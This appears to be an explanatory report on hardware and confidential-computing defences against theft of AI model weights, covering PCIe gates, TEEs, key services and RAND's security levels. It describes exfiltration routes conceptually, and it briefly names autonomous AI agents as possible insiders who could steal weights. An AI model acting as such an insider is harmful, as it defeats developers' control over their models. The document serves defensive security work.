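# Hardware controls on access to AI model weights, and whether they can prevent theft

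## What are model weights, and where in a computer could they be stolen?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model has learned in training. A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, along with some constants it adds. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months. After that they stay fixed, and the developer can store them as a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer, using a fairly short program that does the arithmetic in the right order. One proposed defence is hardware controls, which are components that permit or block access to the weights by rules that the machine's own software cannot change.

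The file's size depends on the number of weights (also called parameters) and how many bits each one takes. One trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte (TB). At 16 bits, the same model takes 2 TB. AI data centres are moving from the 32- and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. This saves memory and power, but it also reduces the amount of data a thief has to copy.

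Producing a weights file costs far more than using one. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need suitable chips to run a stolen model, at an estimated cost (in 2024) of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

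A theft of weights also cannot be undone, because the thief can make further copies on machines that the developer cannot reach. The developer may not notice the theft, since copying leaves the original in place. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release. RAND counted one theft, or arguably two, of models that were among the best of their day, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

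Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and moving it out unnoticed is harder than moving a document.

### The path of the weights through a machine

A chip can only multiply numbers it can access, so a model's weights must be copied from a disk to the chip before the model can answer anyone.

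The weights start in storage, either on a cluster of disks shared by many servers or on drives inside one server. A careful operator encrypts them there and keeps the key on a separate key-management system. Someone who removes a disk, or a storage administrator without access to the key, then gets only encrypted data. Any account or program allowed to request the key can still get the weights. Unmonitored copies are a common weak spot at this stage. Training jobs save snapshots of the weights (checkpoints) so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work, researchers make copies for experiments, and backups accumulate. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

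The file travels from storage across the data-centre network to a server, called the host. If the operator encrypts this traffic, someone who taps the cable learns nothing useful, but the software at each end holds the key. Guo and Tomlinson note that some operators now train a single model across several data centres, which sends some of the traffic over long-distance links where attackers could try to intercept it.

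The host decrypts the file into its main memory, where many more people and programs could read it. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs, and so can an administrator with full rights or an intruder who has gained those rights. Drivers, the system software that operates particular devices, usually run with the same privileges as the operating system. Cloud servers add a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can normally read the memory of all of them, so someone with access to the weights may well work for a different company from the one that owns the model. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of breakouts, in which a customer's code escapes from its virtual machine and reaches the host's memory or another customer's.

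Firmware is the software built into hardware components that starts and runs them, and it sits beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres, because it runs with high privileges, can bypass many ordinary security controls and survives a reinstallation of the operating system. Their main example is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard that staff use to monitor, restart and update the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and can change how the server boots. Someone in the room with the server can use cruder methods, such as the cold boot attack listed by RAND, in which the attacker freezes the memory chips so that their contents survive a restart, then reads what remains.

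Next the weights go over PCIe, the standard link between a host and its accelerators, network cards and disks. These devices use direct memory access (DMA) so that the host's processor doesn't have to move every byte itself. The driver gives the accelerator a memory address and a length, and the accelerator fetches the data from host memory and signals the processor when the transfer is complete. A driver can use the same mechanism to copy the weights from the accelerator back to the host about as easily as it sent them.

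A malicious or compromised device on the link could use DMA to fetch data unrelated to its job, and the operating system would have no record of the individual reads. Modern servers therefore have an IOMMU, a unit between devices and memory that checks each request against a table of the addresses the device may use. This is a good defence against a rogue network card, but it doesn't protect against a compromised operating system, because the operating system or the hypervisor writes the table. Some designers therefore want a hardware gate on the link whose rules the host cannot rewrite. Ordinary PCIe traffic is also unencrypted, so a person who can fit a probe between a card and its slot can record it. Some systems also let a network card read accelerator memory directly by DMA, so weights could leave without passing through host memory.

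The weights end up in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the accelerator has to read weights from this memory for each token, so a busy service keeps them there unencrypted around the clock. The accelerator's firmware can read them, and on an ordinary machine the host's driver can too. Probing the wires is harder than at a PCIe slot because they run inside the package. Data that a program leaves behind in memory can also be stolen. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, which let one program extract another's data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights.

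A terabyte is usually too much for one accelerator, so operators split the model over several and connect them with fast direct links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, within a rack and a high-speed network between racks. In everyday use, these connections carry mostly intermediate results, since each accelerator already holds its slice of the weights. During training they also carry updates to the weights, and they may carry the weights themselves when an operator starts or rearranges a service. The accelerators' firmware and the software that manages the switches are well placed to read or redirect this traffic. NVLink traffic does not cross the host's PCIe link.

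A thief who reads the weights at any of these points still has to get a terabyte of data out of the building. IAPS names three ways out: the main network, the management network that the baseboard controllers use, and covert channels. A cap on outbound data makes this step harder by slowing the transfer.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects a stored file, and encryption in transit protects data on a cable. Both work because nobody needs to compute with the data while it is encrypted. A disk only stores the bytes and a cable only carries them, so neither needs the key.

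Encryption in use has to protect the weights during the calculation, but a chip normally needs the decrypted weights to calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for models of this size. Some piece of hardware therefore has to hold both the key and the decrypted weights. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor, the drivers, several kinds of firmware and every administrator with full rights can also access the weights. Confidential computing tries to shut out most of these, leaving only the chip and a limited amount of code to trust.

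Encryption also gives the attacker a much smaller target, the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights through a side channel (an unintended signal such as power use or radio emission) because such channels are slow. A key is small enough to leak that way. An attacker who already has a copy of the encrypted file, which may have seemed harmless to lose, can then decrypt the weights.

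### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of the figures above. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including unauthorised code, stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks, break-ins and bribery. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 operation. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

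| Attacker class | Comparable to | Level meant to stop it | Some of what the level adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Encryption of stored weights, on a best-effort basis |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Keys in a key-management system; encryption in transit |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Dedicated machines; access only through software that makes copying hard |
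| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use; strong side-channel defences |

RAND thus does not call for protecting weights in use until SL4. At that level, it also stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points and asks for the critical rules to be built into hardware.

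RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The scale has still become the common reference. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into concrete requirements, takes its terminology from RAND. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She stressed that nobody publishes this information, so her estimate is an informed guess, and it is now old.

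### Which thefts a hardware control is aimed at

Hardware controls are mainly meant to stop an attacker who already controls the host's software. This could be an intruder who used a stolen password to gain administrator rights, a dishonest administrator, or the staff of a cloud company. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as possible insiders.

RAND's feasibility scores give a rough idea of what a defender might gain from hardware protection. Its experts put the chance that a single OC3 operation could expand its illegitimate access at over 80 percent. They put the chance of penetrating physically protected hardware at no more than 20 percent for OC3, 20 to 40 percent for OC4 and 40 to 60 percent for OC5. These estimates are not strictly comparable, because the first assumes an average technology company with SL1 protection and the second assumes that the protected device is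 in place. They are also loose averages of opinion, and the experts' views on physical attacks and state attackers varied a great deal. Still, moving the rule into hardware should plausibly stop most criminals and make theft harder for a state, though on these numbers a top-priority state operation would have about an even chance of getting through the device.

Such a control leaves many other routes open. It does not protect a checkpoint left on an unprotected server. It does little against people with the authority to change the rule or approve a release of the weights, and RAND's experts thought bribery more likely than not to work for attackers at OC3 or above. A manufacturer or supplier can also defeat the control by tampering with the protective device before delivery.

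It also does not stop attackers who learn from the model's answers, which a commercial model has to send out. In distillation, they train a new model on those answers to copy the original's abilities without obtaining its weights. In model extraction, they try to calculate the weights from the answers. Researchers have recovered the embedding matrix, one component of a model, from several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

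Research ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors against the methods that developers use to build their models. These methods are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

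## What would a gate on the PCIe link do?

To serve a model, an operator has to move the weights into the accelerators but never has to move them out. When the service shuts down, the operator can erase them, because the original file is still in storage. At four bytes per token, an output of 10,000 tokens a second is 40 kilobytes a second. The PCIe link on an Nvidia H100 can carry about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, more than a million times as much. If a one-terabyte model is split across eight of these accelerators, someone who controls the driver could copy all of it back to the host in about two seconds.

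A gate on the link would use this asymmetry by letting the weights in and stopping bulk data from coming out. "PCIe-level gating" is a loose name for a family of designs, not a single product or standard. Engineers developed most of them to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud company. This affects how well they suit weights, because a cloud customer is supposed to be able to read the data back.

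The asymmetry also has exceptions. Training produces new weights that the operator has to save, so a strict limit on outbound data only suits machines that serve a finished model. Even on those machines, an accelerator that runs short of memory may move gigabytes of its "KV cache" to the host. This cache stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every token.

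### What a gate can check

PCIe carries data in packets. Each packet has a header, which gives its type, its length, the device that sent it and the address or device it is for. A write packet carries its data. A read takes at least two packets, a request and a reply with the data. Weights usually enter an accelerator when it reads them from host memory, and they would usually leave when it writes them to host memory. The host can also read the accelerator's memory directly, through a range of addresses set aside for the purpose.

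A gate could enforce several kinds of rule on this traffic:

| Rule about | Example | What the gate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Only one virtual machine may reach the accelerator | Sender and receiver in the header |
| Addresses | The accelerator may write only to one small buffer in host memory | Address in the header |
| Direction | Bulk data may go in but not out | Packet type and sender |
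| Volume | Only so many bytes may leave per second | Packet length and a counter |
| Encryption | Weights may cross the link only in encrypted form | Keys shared by the two ends |
| Approval | Two people must sign any change to the rules | Signatures and stored public keys |

### What servers already have

The IOMMU already enforces some of these rules with its tables of permitted addresses. Each device has its own table, which the IOMMU looks up using the sender's identity in the packet. The table lists the pages of host memory (usually 4 kilobytes each) that the device may access, and can make a page read-only for that device.

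However, the IOMMU is designed to protect host memory from devices, not to stop the host from taking weights off the accelerator. It does not check the host processor's reads of the accelerator's memory. When a driver orders the accelerator to copy weights into host memory, the driver has normally arranged for the destination to be in the table, so the IOMMU allows the copy.

PCIe access control services (ACS) close a gap in the IOMMU's coverage. A PCIe switch can pass packets directly from one attached device to another, for example from an accelerator to a network card, without going through the IOMMU. With ACS, the switch can block these packets or send them to the IOMMU first, and it can drop packets that carry a false sender identity. Routing packets through the IOMMU slows transfers between devices, so operators of AI servers often turn ACS off.

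Host software configures ACS as well as the IOMMU, so an intruder who controls the operating system can change the rules of both.

### Authenticating the device and encrypting the link

Three related standards take some of these decisions away from the host. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a device prove its identity and report what firmware it runs. The industry body DMTF maintains SPDM and defines version 1.4 in *DSP0274 1.4.0*. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic and detects changes to it. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how a device joins a virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the host's operating system and hypervisor. TDISP uses SPDM to protect the control messages and IDE to protect the data, according to *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators.

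A trusted module on the host's side runs the procedure. On AMD servers this module is firmware on a separate security processor, according to the description of the Linux kernel code that communicates with it. The handshake goes roughly as follows:

1. The module and the device agree on a version of SPDM, on the features each supports, and on the algorithms for hashing and signatures.
2. The device sends certificates that lead back to its manufacturer. It signs a random challenge to prove that it holds the matching private key, and it reports measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
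3. The two sides open an encrypted session and use it to load the IDE keys. In CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, an open-source implementation of this step, each 256-bit key belongs to one stream of traffic on one port. A further command puts the key into use.
4. The module locks the device's interface. From then on the device has to keep its configuration fixed and report tampering, as Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* describes.
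5. Software in the protected virtual machine checks the certificates, the measurements and a report on the locked interface, and decides whether to accept the device.
6. The interface starts running, and the module opens the virtual machine's memory to it, partly by changing the IOMMU's settings.

Linux kernel developers have disagreed about the order of the last steps. In the discussion *Re: TDISP enablement*, AMD's sequence took the interface through the locked state and straight into the running state, but gave the device access to the virtual machine's memory only in a later step. Another participant argued that the interface should not run until the virtual machine had approved it.

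Once the interface is running, each packet has a bit marking whether it belongs to the trusted environment, and the hardware applies extra checks to incoming requests, according to Synopsys' *How PCIe's TDISP Architecture Improves Interface Security*. A manufacturer can adopt part of this system without the rest. Another message in the kernel discussion mentions forthcoming products that support authentication but neither IDE nor TDISP, so a device that can prove its identity may still send its data unencrypted.

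With all three standards in place, a probe on the link captures the data only in encrypted form, a fake accelerator fails the identity check, and the hypervisor can't reconfigure the real one undetected. IDE normally leaves packet headers readable because switches need them for routing, so an eavesdropper can still see how much data moves and where it goes. Researchers have also found flaws in IDE.

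The larger problem for protecting weights is that none of these standards limits what the approved virtual machine may read from the accelerator. If an attacker takes over the software inside that virtual machine, the link's encryption will not stop them from reading the weights.

### A separate controller on the link

Many accelerators in use can't take part in this handshake. Nvidia's A100, for example, has no circuits for decrypting PCIe traffic. In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a separate device, the PCIe Security Controller, to do the work for the accelerator. It sits between the server's PCIe slot and the accelerator, so every packet between the two passes through it. *ccAI* assumes that the attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor and can tap the link. It trusts the protected virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware, and leaves side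 channels out of scope.

The controller sorts packets with two tables of rules. The first makes a coarse selection: it sends read and write requests from the authorised virtual machine on to the second table, and its last rule blocks anything that matches no earlier rule. The second table looks at the packet's type, sender, receiver and address range, and assigns one of three treatments:

- Packets with user data, model parameters or results get encryption and an integrity check, which detects any change to the data.
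- Packets with less sensitive contents, such as generic model code or commands to the accelerator's control registers, get an integrity check but no encryption. The controller also checks some of the values in them, such as the register that tells the accelerator where to find its page table.
- Interrupts and other general signals pass through unchanged.

ccAI adds a software module to the virtual machine to encrypt the weights before they leave protected memory. The controller then decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. Results take the same path in reverse. The accelerator's driver and the user's applications need no changes. When a job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory, and both sides destroy their keys.

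The short connection between the controller and the accelerator carries unencrypted data, so the design seals both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors. The attestation report includes the sensors' status, which lets a remote user check whether anyone has opened the case.

The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Wang and colleagues tested it with five accelerators: Nvidia's A100 and T4, an Nvidia gaming card, Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. They report a slowdown of 0.05 to 5.67 percent, which matches their results for the total time the A100 took to answer with Llama-2-7B, a small language model. The delay before the first token rose by up to 6.13 percent. Across nine language models, the total time rose by at most 4.76 percent. These low figures depended on careful engineering, since an early version took about nine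 times as long to answer. That version exchanged many more messages between the controller and the virtual machine and did not use the processor's encryption instructions.

These tests are good evidence that a packet filter can keep up with one accelerator, but they were far from frontier scale. The largest model had 83 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or about 21 gigabytes. Each controller serves a single accelerator, and the prototype doesn't support Nvidia's SXM modules, the form in which large data centres usually buy its fastest chips. A controller on the PCIe link would also miss traffic that takes another route, such as NVLink.

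*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar controller for a whole rack. The controller sits in a tamper-detecting container with several older accelerators or storage drives and encrypts all their traffic with the outside. Inside the container, devices exchange unencrypted data through the controller, which consults a routing table and allows a transfer only if both devices belong to the same job. A job can span racks, and the controllers then encrypt the traffic between them.

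Dhar and colleagues found an average slowdown of 1.5 to 5 percent on AI, database and file-storage tasks. Their evidence is weaker than ccAI's because they produced a detailed chip layout for the controller's data path but did not manufacture the chip, and they combined real measurements with simulations. Their AI tests used image-recognition networks of at most 380 megabytes. One unit of the controller handles about 13 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model would take around 77 seconds to load through it. That would be acceptable because they describe sending a model to an accelerator as "a one-time cost".

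Wang, Huang and colleagues survey 51 designs, and only three use a separate controller: ccAI, the rack-scale controller and an earlier system called HETEE. Most of the designs for plug-in accelerators put the control inside the accelerator. The survey's comparison suggests this is because a filter on the link can't stop one program on the accelerator from spying on another there, or a probe from reading the accelerator's memory chips. The filter can stop the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading the accelerator or sending it forbidden commands, and it can deal with a tap on the link.

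### An interlock with outside approval

In ccAI, authorised users inside the virtual machine can change the filter's rules while it is running. The host can't, because the rules reach the controller encrypted. This suits a cloud customer, but a developer worried about its own staff may want rule changes to require someone else's consent.

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a gate that could require this. It is the second of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, which are mainly meant to let AI developers prove to a regulator or treaty partner what they are using their chips for without revealing trade secrets. The proposal puts a small, auditable computer called a guarantee processor next to the accelerator and encloses both in a case that reveals or responds to tampering. In the version called an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the only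 path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator, so it can monitor or block that traffic. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the case. The report lists protecting weights from eavesdroppers as one application.

Before a group of accelerators starts working together, the operator must declare which ones will exchange data. Each guarantee processor can then request approval for the connections from an outside authority, possibly with limits on bandwidth or time. The processor encrypts its session key so that only the approved devices can use it. Changes to the gate's rules need signatures from a minimum number of people or organisations named in advance, so a dishonest administrator could not open the gate alone. If the rules required an outside signature, the developer's management could not open it alone either.

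The computing power a gate needs depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne compare the traffic at three points of an H100, counting both directions: about 3,000 gigabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic would take the equivalent of 11 percent of the chip's computing power at the memory connection, 3 percent at NVLink and 0.5 percent at PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the overhead, but they suggest that a gate would need the least computing power on PCIe.

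Building the interlock into the accelerator would make it hardest to remove, but would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would displace the old ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. They hoped for deployment by 2027, so they also looked for parts that operators could add to existing machines.

Their favoured candidate is the network card. Operators can already replace it with another manufacturer's model, and modern cards have their own processors and encryption circuits. Amazon uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary in a similar way. But a gate in the network card would control only what goes through that card. The host could still read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, so the protection would depend on the host having no other way to send the data out.

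When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, the interlock was a proposal without measured results. The flexHEG prototype they mention measured an accelerator's power use but did not control its data path.

### Loading the weights and reading them back

Suppose an accelerator behind a gate like ccAI's has to load a 125-gigabyte share of a model. Software in the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights, puts them in a buffer in host memory and writes a command containing the buffer's address to the accelerator's control registers. The gate checks that the command came from the virtual machine, that the registers are in a permitted range and that nobody has altered the command, then lets it through.

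The accelerator then fetches the data. Each PCIe read request can cover at most 4 kilobytes, so the whole transfer takes around 30 million requests. The gate checks and decrypts the replies as they arrive and passes the weights on. The accelerator can begin work within seconds.

The gate would block a request to read the weights back if it came from the host's operating system or a network card, because the request would match no rule. A request from the virtual machine would succeed, because one of Wang and colleagues' sample rules lets the virtual machine send read requests to the accelerator's data region without further checks. The gate would encrypt the data in the reply, but the virtual machine has the key. A cloud customer needs this access to collect results, but an intruder in the virtual machine could use it to copy the weights.

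A gate designed for weights would need stricter rules. It could block every direct read of the accelerator's memory, whoever sends it, but the intruder could still order the accelerator to write its memory out to the host. This order also arrives as a command from an authorised sender, much like the one that started the load. The packets that follow identify the accelerator as the sender and an address in host memory as the destination, but not which part of the accelerator's memory the data came from. The gate therefore can't enforce a rule such as "never send anything from the region that holds the weights".

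Inspecting the outgoing data would not help much either. The gate could compare it with the weights, but a program on the accelerator could scramble or compress the weights before sending them.

A gate can inspect packets and addresses but not the purpose of a transfer. Dhar and colleagues note that traffic on the link does not reveal how an accelerator is configured, and that their controller cannot observe what the accelerator is executing. They therefore control how each job starts. The controller resets each older accelerator to its factory settings, gives it to one customer at a time and contributes to an attestation report that the customer checks before sending any secrets. These steps keep a job from starting with a bad configuration. They offer less protection against an attacker who later exploits a flaw in approved software, because the resulting packets can look normal.

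Petrie and Aarne would give the gate more information. Their guarantee processor might read the accelerator's memory, scan the code it runs or repeat a sample of its calculations to check the results. The processor would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to recheck the work of just one of the chip's 192 processing units. A device that analyses AI workloads is also much more complex than a packet filter, which makes it harder to audit and gives attackers more possible ways in.

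A simpler gate can still limit the direction and volume of traffic, since both are visible in the packets. It could let the accelerator write only to a small output buffer and count the bytes. But moving the KV cache to the host looks just like theft, because gigabytes of unidentifiable data leave the accelerator. Wang and colleagues tested swapping a 3-gigabyte cache. The swapping alone cut performance to about 83 percent of normal, and their controller reduced it by less than 2 percent more. Their controller allowed this traffic, but a strict volume limit would block it.

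An operator could avoid the conflict by buying enough accelerator memory that swapping is unnecessary. Or the gate could encrypt the cache with a key that never leaves it, much as the interlock encrypts data that leaves its case. The host could then store and return the cache without being able to read it. Only the model's answers would have to leave in readable form, and they need so little bandwidth that the gate could hold them to a low fixed rate.

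## How does confidential computing protect weights while they are in use?

Unlike a hardware gate, which restricts the data that may cross a link, confidential computing restricts access to the key that decrypts the weights. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip, and the key goes only to a TEE running software that the developer has approved. The protected virtual machine that ccAI relies on is one kind of TEE.

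A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, out of the TEE's memory, and disables debugging tools that could expose the data inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what code it has loaded. On servers, the TEE is often a whole "confidential virtual machine". Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which a circuit in the processor uses to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on its way back.

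### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for running a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar procedure for its own chips. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

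1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then usually encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key service. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The developer audits and builds the program that will load the weights, and records its measurement, or hash.
3. A machine starts up. Each stage hashes the next one before running it, so the final record covers the firmware, the operating system and the loading program.
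4. The CPU and the accelerator each sign a report of their measurements. Certificates link the signing keys to the chips' manufacturers.
5. The loading program sends the reports to the key service, along with a new public key that the attestation covers.
6. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
7. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the new public key and sends it back. The host passes this message along but can't read it.
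8. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the TEE, and the accelerator starts work.
9. Users' prompts can arrive encrypted, and the answers can leave encrypted. This protects the users' data more than the weights.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Nvidia says its design does not cover vulnerabilities in the application. If the approved program has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE, the attacker can read the weights there.

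The approved program may also differ from the one the auditors read. An attacker who controls the build machine could add malicious code as the machine turns the source code into a finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties build the program independently and check that they get the same result.

The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loading program when it finds flaws in them. If a flawed version's measurement stays on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key through the normal check and then exploit the flaw.

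### Who controls the key

An attacker who can change the rules for releasing the decryption key can get the weights without breaking the TEE. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the weights.

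The two companies compare three places to keep the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient and may already support attestation checks. But the cloud company has physical and network access to it, so this option does not protect against the cloud company or anyone who has broken into the company's systems.

The developer could run the key service on its own server instead. The cloud company would then no longer decide when to release the key, but the developer would have to store the key securely and check attestations correctly, both of which are hard to engineer. The developer's own administrators might still be able to change the policy.

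The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively including this. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so in those the key service would have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory.

Several parties could also share control of the key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company is exploring designs in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. An intruder or a dishonest manager at one organisation could not release the key alone if every server had to agree. But if any one server could release it, each additional server would give attackers another target.

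The key service relies on the chip vendor to certify which chips are genuine, though the vendor doesn't need to hold the key to the weights. Nvidia's GPUs carry certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root certificate, and Nvidia publishes the approved measurements for its firmware and drivers. The key service can also have Nvidia or Intel do the checking. Someone who stole the vendor's signing keys could forge an attestation and have the key to the weights sent to an ordinary computer. Adding more key servers would not prevent this if they all accepted the same vendor's signatures.

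Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key, whichever option a developer chooses. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

### Native support and bridging

The protected area must also include the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this, depending on whether the accelerator has its own TEE.

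An accelerator with native support for confidential computing can isolate its memory, encrypt and decrypt data, and attest to its own state. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the host passes along encrypted data. The more common version, which Nvidia's design follows, uses two trusted execution environments (TEEs). A program in the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across. This version exposes the weights to more software because they are unencrypted in the confidential virtual machine for a time.

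The bridged approach is for accelerators without these features. The CPU's TEE takes exclusive control of the accelerator, either because the hardware blocks all other access to the PCIe link or because the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, counts as the TEE. The hardware could also let the host write to some of the accelerator's memory but not read it, which would suit weights well. But the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper says that bridging is "not airtight".

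Anthropic said in June 2025 that it was working on a bridged system, because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Most of its inference software would run outside the trusted area, where engineers could change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the weights and operate the accelerator. The loader would run only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires several engineers to review the code.

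This could solve a problem with the PCIe gates described earlier, where an intruder in the inference software could order the accelerator to send the weights back. In Anthropic's design, the intruder would also need a signed program that sends them. But Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The design therefore offers more protection against a break-in at Anthropic than against a dishonest cloud company. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage.

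Few commercial accelerators have native support for confidential computing. Wang and colleagues' survey of 51 designs includes four from industry, and only Nvidia's H100 is an accelerator. The other three, from AMD, Intel and Arm, extend a CPU's TEE to attached devices. AMD's design, SEV-TIO, belongs to its server processors and doesn't by itself give AMD's accelerators a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to isolate and attest host software in the clouds that offer Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips, but the H100 is their only example of native support in an accelerator. A developer using TPUs or Trainium in mid-2025 would probably have needed some form of bridging.

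### How Nvidia protects the GPU

Nvidia introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the software and the chip and by using Nvidia's patents and the open parts of its drivers.

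In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region". A firewall on the chip stops the host from reading this region over PCIe, and hides most of the control registers that the host could normally read. Gu and colleagues tested whether the registers were hidden by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of register addresses, which took about 4.2 million reads. About 99.78 percent returned zero, and another 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the exposed ones are harmless.

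The driver in the confidential virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using SPDM, the device authentication protocol described in the previous section. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different tasks and directions. Gu and colleagues describe a transfer of weights to the GPU roughly as follows, though they had to infer parts of it because Nvidia's CUDA software is closed:

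1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights in its private memory.
2. It puts the encrypted weights in a staging buffer, an area of host memory that both the GPU and the host can access.
3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches them and checks that nobody has changed them.
4. The copy engine decrypts them into the protected region.

Data leaving the GPU takes the same path in reverse. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside the region. A malicious program on the GPU therefore can't write the weights directly into host memory. It has to use a copy engine, which encrypts them with a key that the host doesn't have. As in ccAI, the virtual machine does have the key, so an intruder there can still copy the weights.

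According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory and relies on a firewall to keep others out. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

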